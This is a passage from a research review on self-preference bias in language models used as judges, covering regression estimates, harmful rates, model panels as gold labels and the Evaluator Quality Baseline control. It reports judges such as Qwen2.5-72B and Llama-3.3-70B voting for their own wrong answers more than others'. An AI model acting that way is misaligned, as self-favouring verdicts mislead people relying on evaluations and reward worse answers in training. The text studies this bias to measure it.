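GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet higher than predicted. The regression estimates this family bias only from scores given to other models in the family, so a judge's bias towards itself can't inflate the estimate.

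The bonuses were small. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe the self-preference bias they observed as comparable to a difference of 0.02, their example of a gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias of that size could therefore decide which of the two ranks higher when either is the judge. The researchers counted an estimate as significant if its 90% confidence interval excluded zero. With nine judges, that standard would produce about one false positive on average even if no judge were biased, so a single marginal result is weak evidence. However, the same judges kept standing out when the researchers changed the method.

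Self-preference also varied with the quality being rated, which the overall figures don't show. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness, and Mistral Large did so on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B's negative result came largely from faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between models but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers. Most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that some models may have been trained on the older summary datasets, but they could not test this.

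### How far the regression solves the problem of quality

The regression handles leniency well and doesn't depend on a small group of lost pairs, but it does need accurate human scores. If those scores contain random error, the regression removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest ends up in the judge's estimated bonus for its own answers. Suppose a judge scores every answer exactly right, and its own answers are truly better than others' by 0.04 on average. If only half the variation in the human scores reflects real quality, βⱼ comes out at 0.5, so the regression accounts for 0.02 of the difference and attributes the other 0.02 to self-preference.

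The human scores may well have been that noisy. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness to about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness. By the usual formula for combining raters, a reliability of 0.28 for one person becomes about 0.54 for the mean of three, which is close to the half in the example. The researchers argue that α understates agreement when almost every answer gets the same high mark, and point out that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. But when marks are that uniform, frequent agreement is weak evidence that raters can tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

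If rating errors were the whole explanation, strong models would appear to favour themselves and weak ones would appear to do the opposite. Some results fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models in the study, appeared to favour themselves, while Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest, appeared to do the opposite. When the researchers narrowed the range of quality by removing the two weakest models' answers, the estimates became slightly smaller, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. Rating errors also would not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, favoured itself, or why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to Claude v2, which was not one of the best models in the group. The estimates also stayed similar when scores from other families' judges replaced the human ones.

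Overall, this is better evidence of undeserved self-preference than Wataoka and colleagues' gap, but the exact size of the bonus is uncertain. The study also found that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 favoured their own answers in a second dataset, HELM-Instruct, in which crowdworkers had rated answers by four models from 2023. This gives the finding some support from different raters, though with only two judges and four models. *Skewed Score*, also from 2025, demonstrates a related regression method on simulated data, so it provides no evidence about real judges.

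Apart from the problem of noise, the regression does not separate harmful from legitimate self-preference, as Roytburg and colleagues point out. A bonus of 0.02 could come from a judge that overrates its bad answers, or from one that only slightly overrates its good ones. The first would do more damage because it would reward mistakes.

### What human labels can't settle

Extra raters can reduce random errors, but few studies use them. In PRIMEAPE, one annotator labelled each pair and someone else reviewed the work, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure how often two people would have disagreed. The difficult pairs also matter most for measuring bias. *Breaking the Mirror*, a 2025 study, took its gold labels from a panel of models. Human evaluators agreed with the panel in 80.2% of all cases but in only 43.8% of the cases that the panel's labels had marked as bias, so human labels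 would have contradicted more than half of those bias findings.

Some disagreements are about taste, and adding more people doesn't resolve them. The PRIMEAPE annotators preferred the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while the judges preferred it in 64.9%. These averages conceal large differences between languages. Annotators preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time when rating relevance in Hindi, but only 58.6% of the time in English. If such votes are the gold labels, a judge that favours length less than the Hindi annotators do will look biased against models that write long answers. If it writes short answers itself, it will also look biased in its own favour.

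Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their regression assumes that the judge and the human raters share any other biases, such as a taste for length or style. If they don't, the difference can look like self-preference or hide it. Adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates. They did not check style, which is harder to measure. A judge that likes bullet points more than the raters do, and also uses more of them, would still receive a positive γⱼ. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the raters' taste is the right standard. It is for a company that wants to please users like those raters, but it may not be for someone checking medical advice.

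People's standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied nearly 1.3 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that named a winner, though, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Old votes about which of two answers is better are therefore probably still usable, but a score of 4 out of 5 from 2023 may not mean the same as a 4 from a year later. Researchers who use single scores as gold labels would have to collect them at about the same time, or have people re-rate some unchanged answers in each period to correct for the shift, which is close to what Chen and colleagues recommend.

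Cost is probably the main reason so few studies use human labels. PRIMEAPE's annotators earned $25 an hour on average and spent 12 minutes on each pair, because they had to choose a winner and write a reason for each of five criteria. That is $5 a pair, or about $11,000 for the 2,205 pairs, before training and review. Each useful pair costs more when the model is strong, because only the pairs it loses can reveal harmful self-preference. At the same rate, a table like GPT-4's would cost about $11,200 and contain only 278 such pairs, each with a single, fallible vote. Votes without written reasons would be cheaper, but collecting several per pair would cancel much of the saving.

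Measuring self-preference in new models also requires new human labels. Wataoka and colleagues wanted to include Llama 2 and Llama 3, but could not measure their self-preference because the Chatbot Arena collection had no votes on their answers. Work on current models has the same problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Judging the resulting 4,960 answers properly takes a physician's knowledge, and Ansari and colleagues consider human review on this scale too expensive and time-consuming. Their own physician review was unfinished when they published, so their measures of self-preference compare each judge with the other seven models instead of with doctors.

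## Using checkable answers and panels of other models as the standard

Researchers who can't afford human graders can get gold labels by setting problems with known answers and having a program mark the results, or by asking a group of other language models which answer is better. The main examples are two 2025 papers from different research groups, both with a first author named Chen. Their findings seem to conflict on whether larger models are more biased.

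### Maths, facts and code

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (from MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). A maths answer is correct if it matches the known result, a multiple-choice answer if it picks the right letter, and a program if it passes its tests.

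The judges were 11 open models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given each judge different rivals, which made it hard to compare judges. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders and replied with a single token for A, B or a tie. If it picked a winner in one order and a tie in the other, the researchers counted the winner. If it picked different winners, they recorded a tie.

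Most of the analysis uses only the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, so it is clear which should win. The researchers calculated two figures from these pairs. The first is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were right, which they use to measure legitimate self-preference. The second, the harmful rate, is how often the judge voted for itself when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. The table gives both figures for five of the judges, averaged over the seven rivals.

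| Judge | Maths: self-votes that were right | Maths: harmful rate | Facts: self-votes that were right | Facts: harmful rate | Code: self-votes that were right | Code: harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 30.1% | 53.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 57.5% | 41.2% | 53.7% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 46.9% | 86.8% | 39.6% |
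| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 81.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 84.1% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

Models that solved more problems voted for their own answers more often, and a larger share of those votes were right. They were also better judges overall, with correlations between problem score and judging accuracy of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. But when a strong model got a problem wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to vote for its own wrong answer, especially in maths and factual questions and less so in code.

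The share of self-votes that were right is a poor measure of fairness, because a model that is usually right will score well even if it always votes for itself. Qwen2.5-72B came close to doing this on factual questions against Llama-3.2-1B. Whenever Llama was right and Qwen was wrong, Qwen voted for itself, a harmful rate of 100%. Yet 92.7% of its votes for itself were right, because it had the only correct answer in at least 91% of the pairs. Against GPT-4o, its harmful rate was 20.7%, but only 45.0% of its votes for itself were right, because GPT-4o is much stronger than Llama. So although this share rises with model strength, the rise doesn't show that stronger judges are fairer.

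The harmful rate also varied with the rival model. Llama-3.2-1B probably got some multiple-choice questions right by luck and gave poor explanations, which a judge could reasonably find unconvincing. GPT-4o's correct answers were probably easier to recognise as correct.

### How solid are the harmful rates?

The most striking harmful rate, Qwen2.5-72B's 86.2% in maths, is less reliable than it looks. It is a simple average of seven rates: 100% against five rivals, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak rival solves, so some of the 100% rates are probably based on only a few problems each, yet the average weights all seven rates equally. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 wrong maths answers from Qwen2.5-72B. Using vote probabilities instead of verdicts, they found an average preference of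 54.1% for those answers.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also compare two figures that probably treat ties differently. They point out that 86% is far above the 55% of all maths comparisons in which Qwen2.5-72B chose itself. Against Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Qwen judge chose its own answer on six of the 500 maths problems (1.2%). Its published harmful rate against the same rival is 72.7%, which would take at least eight such choices (8 out of 11). The researchers probably calculated harmful rates from a forced choice between A and B, although their definition allows ties. A forced choice turns some ties into votes for the judge's own answer, which would raise the harmful rates.

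Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar pattern with another checkable task. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that averaged 4,200 words, and gave reasons for their choices. Each model then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The researchers discarded any verdict that changed with the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest judge, picked its own answer 73% of the time, though that answer was right only 66% of the time. The weaker models picked their own answers less often than those answers were right. The three larger models were also much less accurate when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was a better judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but did worse than both Llama 4 models on these pairs.

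### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether judges make fewer harmful choices if they reason before they vote. Five of the judges wrote a short chain of reasoning, usually 100 to 400 tokens, before giving a verdict. For long reasoning, the researchers used five Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. These five wrote about 400 to 1,500 tokens on average. The average harmful rates for the five judges in each condition were as follows.

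| Task | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| Facts | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| Code | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

The smaller improvement on factual questions makes sense. A judge can find a mistake in a calculation or program by working through it, but if the judge has learned a wrong fact, its reasoning is likely to repeat the error.

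The comparison between verdict only and short reasoning is more useful because the same models judged the same answers. The long-reasoning judges are different models that wrote different answers, so their harmful rates cover different mistakes. Ties may still explain part of the drop between verdict only and short reasoning. Judges that reasoned could declare a tie, and if verdict-only judges had to choose A or B, some of their undeserved votes for themselves may have become ties under short reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues later found that reasoning did not consistently help, and some Qwen judges favoured themselves more after reasoning.

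### How a small bias can hide many undeserved wins

DeepSeek-V3's excess of seven points in the reading test is a net figure. Roytburg and colleagues give a formula that splits such a figure into its two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate).

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the gold label favours the judge's own answer. The legitimate rate is the share of those pairs in which the judge votes for itself, which differs from the share of its self-votes that are correct. The first product in the formula covers pairs in which the judge votes for itself although the gold label does not favour its answer. The second covers pairs in which the gold label favours the judge's answer but the judge does not vote for itself.

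Take a judge with an accuracy of 0.6, a harmful rate of 0.4 and a legitimate rate of 0.8. Its bias is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04.

In 1,000 pairs, this judge's own answer is worse in 400, and it picks that answer in 160 of them. Its answer is better in the other 600, but it picks the rival's in 120 of them. It therefore picks its own answer 640 times, although that answer is better only 600 times. The bias of 0.04 reflects only the 40 extra wins, but 280 verdicts were wrong, 160 of them in the judge's own favor. On the same pairs, a judge with a harmful rate of 0.1 and a legitimate rate of 1 would have the same bias with only 40 wrong verdicts.

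Which figure matters depends on how people use the judge. A leaderboard that reports only win rates would be off by four points with either judge. In training, where each verdict can reward an answer, the first judge would reward four times as many of its own worse answers as the second judge would.

The formula also shows what happens when a judge votes at random. Its harmful and legitimate rates are both 0.5, and the formula reduces to

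bias = 0.5 − accuracy.

A model that picks winners by coin toss would therefore have a measured bias, even though its choices don't depend on who wrote the answers. The bias would be 0.4 in its own favour for a weak model whose answers should win 10% of the time, and 0.4 against itself for a strong model whose answers should win 90% of the time.

### Three models as the gold judge

Most language-model tasks have no answer key. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judge. Its DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers.

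The researchers took 500 items from each of three collections: general instructions (AlpacaEval), questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA), and news for translation from German to English (WMT19). They limited AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA answers to 200 words to reduce the effect of length. The main judges were Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, none of them from the same families as the panel. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the answer with the higher average vote probability won.

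Chen, Wang and colleagues justify the score with a simple model. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. An unbiased judge chooses the first answer with probability σ(δ), and the biased judge does so with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is the average of

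σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

Subtracting the panel's verdict removes most of the effect of quality, although the DBG paper argues that it removes all of it. The same bias still produces different scores against different rivals. With a bias of b = 0.5 and two equally good answers, the judge's preference for its own answer rises from 0.50 to 0.62, which gives a DBG score of 12 points. If its own answer is much better (a quality gap of δ = 3), the preference rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, which gives a score of 2 points. The bias has less effect when one answer is clearly better, so a DBG score close to zero can mean either that the judge is fair or that its own answer was much better than the rival's.

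### Results by version, size and reasoning ability

The researchers first compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Some models favoured their own outputs both before and after, so the bias can't come from post-training alone. Post-training didn't generally make the bias worse, either. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 25.6% to 0.2%.

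Those two scores seem to come from comparing the two versions with each other, with the post-trained version giving itself 82.0% of the wins. If so, the panel gave the post-trained version 81.8% and the untrained version 18.2%, while the untrained version gave itself about 44%. Choosing at random would have given the untrained version 50%, so its high score may mainly show that it was a poor judge.

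Larger models overrated their own answers much less. When Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B judged each other's answers, the larger scored 0.4% on this bias and the smaller 21.6%. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, each compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7%, and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1%. The largest, with 72 billion, slightly underrated itself, giving itself 52.3% of the wins when the panel gave it 54.5%.

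The smallest Qwen's score also looks like the result of guessing. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the same data, found that it gave its own losing answers an average preference of 49.8%. A judge that votes at random, and whose own answers should win about 8% of the time, would score 41.7%.

For reasoning ability, the researchers compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, again with Llama-3.1-70B as the rival.

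| Judge | Wins it gave itself | Wins the panel gave it | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary model) | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning model) | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models aren't necessarily less biased. The table supports that conclusion but little more. If a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of the 500 questions, chance alone can move the score by about four points in either direction. QwQ-32B's answers were also so good that its score could not have exceeded 7.6% even if it had picked its own answer every time.

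The researchers had less success with the commercial models Claude-3.5-Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus. They had no vote probabilities for these models, and more than 45% of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers. With those verdicts excluded, Claude-3.5-Haiku chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the panel chose Claude's answer 88.0% of the time. But the panel's figure appears to cover all the questions, while Claude's covers only those where its verdict didn't change with the order. If Claude's answers were clearly better on those questions, its higher figure could be justified.

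In a further experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same post-training on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations. The models' self-preference scores were then 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the versions that their developers had post-trained separately. This fits the idea that judges favour themselves less when their rivals write and judge as they do. Rewriting both models' answers in a single style also lowered the scores.

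### Why larger models look worse in one study and better in the other

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models are more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers are wrong, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models are less biased. Both findings can be true because the first group measured only pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse, and the second measured the net effect over all pairs.

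For example, a strong model might have the better answer in 90% of comparisons, with a harmful rate of 0.8 and a legitimate rate of 0.95. Its bias is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.035. A weak model that has the better answer in 20% of comparisons and picks at random has a bias of 0.3, though its harmful rate is only 0.5. When its own answer is worse, the strong model is more likely to pick it anyway, but this happens so rarely that it adds little to the model's bias.

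But the different measures don't fully explain the difference in results. When Roytburg and colleagues calculated harmful rates for the AlpacaEval comparisons, these also fell with size, from 49.8% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 22.3% for the one with 32 billion parameters. On maths and factual questions, the rates for Qwen judges rose with size. The kind of task therefore seems to matter, so results from checkable problems may not apply to open-ended writing.

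Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to open-ended work. They argue that the likely causes, such as a preference for familiar wording, come from the model rather than the task. They also point out that parts of open-ended work can be checked, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. A judge that favors its own wrong answers in a quiz will probably favor its own false claims in an essay.

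This argument applies best to factual mistakes. A model that gets a factual question wrong often makes the same mistake as a judge, so it picks its own wrong answer. When two models write a poem or a polite email, there is usually no such mistake to repeat. The studies that use checkable answers also leave out pairs in which both answers are right, where a preference for familiar wording could most easily decide the result. They are therefore good evidence that judges favor their own wrong answers, but weak evidence about how judges choose between two acceptable pieces of writing.

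### Can three models replace human graders?

Panels of models can judge writing that has no checkable answer, but their verdicts may be wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval questions, with answers from the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1. The panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and the humans gave it 63%. They agreed on 74% of the individual questions, whereas they would have agreed on about 54% if they had voted independently with the same win rates.

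Those disagreements matter less for the DBG score than for harmful rates. They went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, which is why the win rates were so close. A harmful rate depends on knowing which answers are worse, so mistakes on individual questions affect it directly. In earlier work with a panel, humans rejected more than half of the cases marked as bias.

Even for win rates, the check is too small to validate scores of a few points. With 100 questions and 26 disagreements, the panel's true error for this pair could be about ten points above or below the three-point error the researchers observed. Both models were Llama models, so the test can't show whether the panel treats Llama and Qwen answers equally.

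The choice of panel members changed some scores noticeably. DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting for the experiment on style, so the researchers removed it from the panel. On the models' original answers, Llama-3.1-70B's score then rose from 0.4% to 3.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 21.6% to 18.7%. The two scores add up to 22.0% with either panel, because the panel's verdict cancels out of the sum, as the gold label did in Panickssery and colleagues' argument about preferences that add up to more than one. The panel only affects how the 22 points are divided between the two judges.

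Roytburg and colleagues measured agreement between members of the same panel using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Each pair scored between 0.60 and 0.68. They took this as support for the labels but warned against treating the labels as definitive. Models can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.

Recent work suggests that shared mistakes are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of k models is

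k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. For pairwise comparisons, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At these two correlations, a panel of three would be worth between 1.7 and 2.1.

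Adding more models or choosing them from different developers may not help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, and mixing model families was not enough to make the errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the shared errors.

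A judge that shares the panel's tastes can look fairer than it would if compared with humans. Suppose humans give a model's bullet-pointed answers 50% of the wins, the panel gives them 58% because its members like bullet points, and the model gives itself 60%. The DBG score is 2 percentage points, but the gap with human opinion is 10. The DBG score is more useful for testing whether the model favours its own answers more than other models favour them, but the gap with human opinion is needed to tell whether its verdicts will match what people want.

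A panel member can also be more directly related to the judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, and the panel that rated it included DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 favoured the distilled model's answers for that reason, the panel's 49.0% was too high and the distilled model's bias was larger than 4.8%.

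## Whether judge error on hard questions explains the result

Rates of harmful self-preference are calculated only from questions on which the judge's own answer lost. Roytburg and colleagues object that the judge may simply be guessing on these questions. Its votes for its own wrong answers are evidence of favouritism only if it would vote less often for another model's wrong answers.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

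Roytburg and colleagues test this directly with a control called the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and measure the judge's preference for its own wrong answer, averaged over both orders of the two answers. Then they replace the judge's answer with one from a proxy, another model that also got the question wrong, and measure the preference again. The rival's answer stays the same. If there are several proxies for a question, they average over all of them.

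For each question x, the result is a difference between two preferences:

Δs(x) = s(x, own wrong answer, rival's answer) − s(x, stand-in's wrong answer, rival's answer).

If the judge gives its own wrong answer 0.60 and the stand-in's wrong answer 0.55, the difference is 0.05. A judge that guesses gives both 0.50, so its difference is zero. The question is equally hard in both comparisons, so the subtraction removes the effect of difficulty. On open-ended tasks, an answer is "wrong" if the rival's answer is better according to the gold label.

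The average difference is the judge's excess preference for its own answers. To test whether chance could explain it, the researchers use a paired t-test, which divides the average by its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences over the square root of their number). Suppose the differences have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.30. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.03 and the ratio is 1.67, which is borderline significant. With 400 questions, the ratio is 3.33, which chance would rarely produce. The test is one-sided, so it can detect a judge that favours its own answers but not one that disfavours them.

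### Four studies re-run

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. They re-ran the maths, factual and coding questions from Chen, Wei and colleagues; the open-ended tasks from Chen, Wang and colleagues; the reading test from Mahbub and Feng; and the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-5.2 supplied the missing gold labels for the summaries, using a prompt the researchers had first checked against a small number of human judgments.

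The results vary widely between judges. In the table below, the vote for the stand-in equals the vote for the judge's own answer minus the excess.

| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for stand-in's losing answer | Excess (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH-500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
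| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts (MMLU) | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

The smallest Qwen model guessed, which fits the objection. It gave about half its vote to any losing answer, whoever wrote it. By contrast, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were much better at rejecting other models' wrong answers than their own.

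In GPT-4's row, any sign that it favoured its own losing summaries disappears, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 underrates itself. The stand-ins were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, even where GPT-5.2 preferred the rival's.

Raw harmful rates are also a poor guide to which judges are worst. In code, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own failing programs only 25.8% of the vote, one of the lowest figures among the eleven judges, but its excess of 10.3 points was the highest.

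Averaged over judges, the results for each task are as follows.

| Task | Judges | Average vote for own losing answer | Average excess (points) | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 11 | 39.4% | 2.0 | 2 |
| Facts | 11 | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Code | 11 | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 |
| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 |
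| Reading | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
| News summaries (two collections) | 2 | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 |

### Where the 89.6% comes from

The paper and its conference page describe its best-known number, 89.6%, in incompatible ways. The abstract of the preprint, first posted in January 2026 and unchanged on this point in the June version, says that the confound it identifies "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". In the body of the paper, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract on the paper's page at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reverses this, saying that the findings that stay significant cover 89.6% of the total "self-preference probability mass". A lay summary on the same page says that the signature of true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances.

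The tables support the version in the body. For each judge and task, Roytburg and colleagues calculate how far the figure falls when they replace the vote for the judge's own answer with the excess. In maths, for example, Qwen2.5-72B's figure falls from 54.1 to 20.0, a drop of 63.0%. The 50 drops outside the news summaries average 89.5%, which matches the headline apart from rounding. The lay summary can't be right, because 28 of the 54 results, including those for news summaries, remain significant. The ICML abstract can't be right either, because those 28 hold only 54% of the original vote probability, or 51% if results with more cases count for more.

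Even the version that the tables support does not show that nine-tenths of the bias was an error. The starting figure is the whole probability that a judge votes for its own losing answer, which can be well above zero even for an unbiased judge. A judge that flips a coin starts at 50% and ends at zero, so the calculation shows a 100% reduction even though the judge had no bias. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers 70% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time is badly biased, with an excess of 20 points, yet the calculation attributes 71% of its starting figure to error. The drop would be zero only for a judge that never voted for another model's wrong answer.

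Negative results push the average drop up further. Llama-3.2-3B's fall from 18.7 to −12.6 on factual questions counts as a drop of 167%, which offsets the smaller drops of judges that do favour themselves. Across the same 50 results, judges gave their own losing answers 38.8% of the vote on average, 4.8 percentage points more than they gave stand-ins' losing answers.

### The judge may still believe its own wrong answer

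A positive excess doesn't have to mean favouritism either. In a comment on Panickssery and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum post about their work, a reader suggested that a judge implicitly answers the question again and compares the result with the answer it is grading. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the judge tends to approve of its own. The reader added that the same would happen with two people, or with one person on two occasions.

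Judge error on hard questions can produce a large excess under the swap. For example, a question might ask "How many leap years were there from 1897 to 1903?" with the options 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer is 0, because 1900 was not a leap year, but the judge has answered 1 because it wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. Suppose that when it works through the question again, it gets 1 in 70% of cases, 0 in 20%, and 2 or 3 in 5% each. It votes for whichever candidate matches its new result and guesses if neither does.

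Against a rival that answered 0, the judge's own answer gets 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the votes. If a stand-in that answered 2 replaces the judge's answer, the judge votes for the stand-in when it gets 2 itself and guesses when it gets 1 or 3, so the stand-in receives 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425 of the votes. The judge's own answer therefore has an excess of 32.5 percentage points, even though the judge ignored who wrote each answer. If the stand-in had also answered 1, the excess would be zero.

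Roytburg and colleagues ran this last comparison as a check, keeping only stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that the swap changed only the reasoning. In a second check, they kept only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in points for five of the eleven judges, averaged over maths, facts and code, with standard errors.

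| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 ± 1.5 | −3.1 ± 1.9 | −3.9 ± 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 ± 1.4 | −4.8 ± 2.1 | −6.1 ± 1.0 |

With identical wrong answers, the top three judges in the table kept a clear excess and the other eight had none. Belief in the final answer therefore can't be the whole explanation for those three, though it may account for part of Qwen2.5-72B's excess. (The first column doesn't quite agree with the main results, where Qwen2.5-72B's excesses on the three tasks average 16.5, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

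Belief could still matter at an earlier stage. Two solutions can reach the same mistake by different steps, and a judge may find the steps it would have taken itself more convincing. Mahbub and Feng's attempts to disguise authorship fit this idea. They found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but that paraphrasing away all the stylistic cues, which leaves the judge's argument intact, could undo the reduction.

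In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to prefer. Self-preference disappeared when the prompt didn't reveal which model had selected each set.

### Poor matches, doubtful labels and small samples

The swap works only if the stand-in's wrong answer is about as bad as the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues match answers only on whether each lost to the rival. But a large model may fail a maths problem through a slip in the last line, while a small one goes wrong in the first. A competent judge will reject the second answer more confidently, and the difference will look like self-preference. For a weak judge the bias is reversed, because its own mistakes are cruder than the stand-in's. Poor matching could therefore produce the observed pattern of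 positive excesses for large models and negative ones for small models.

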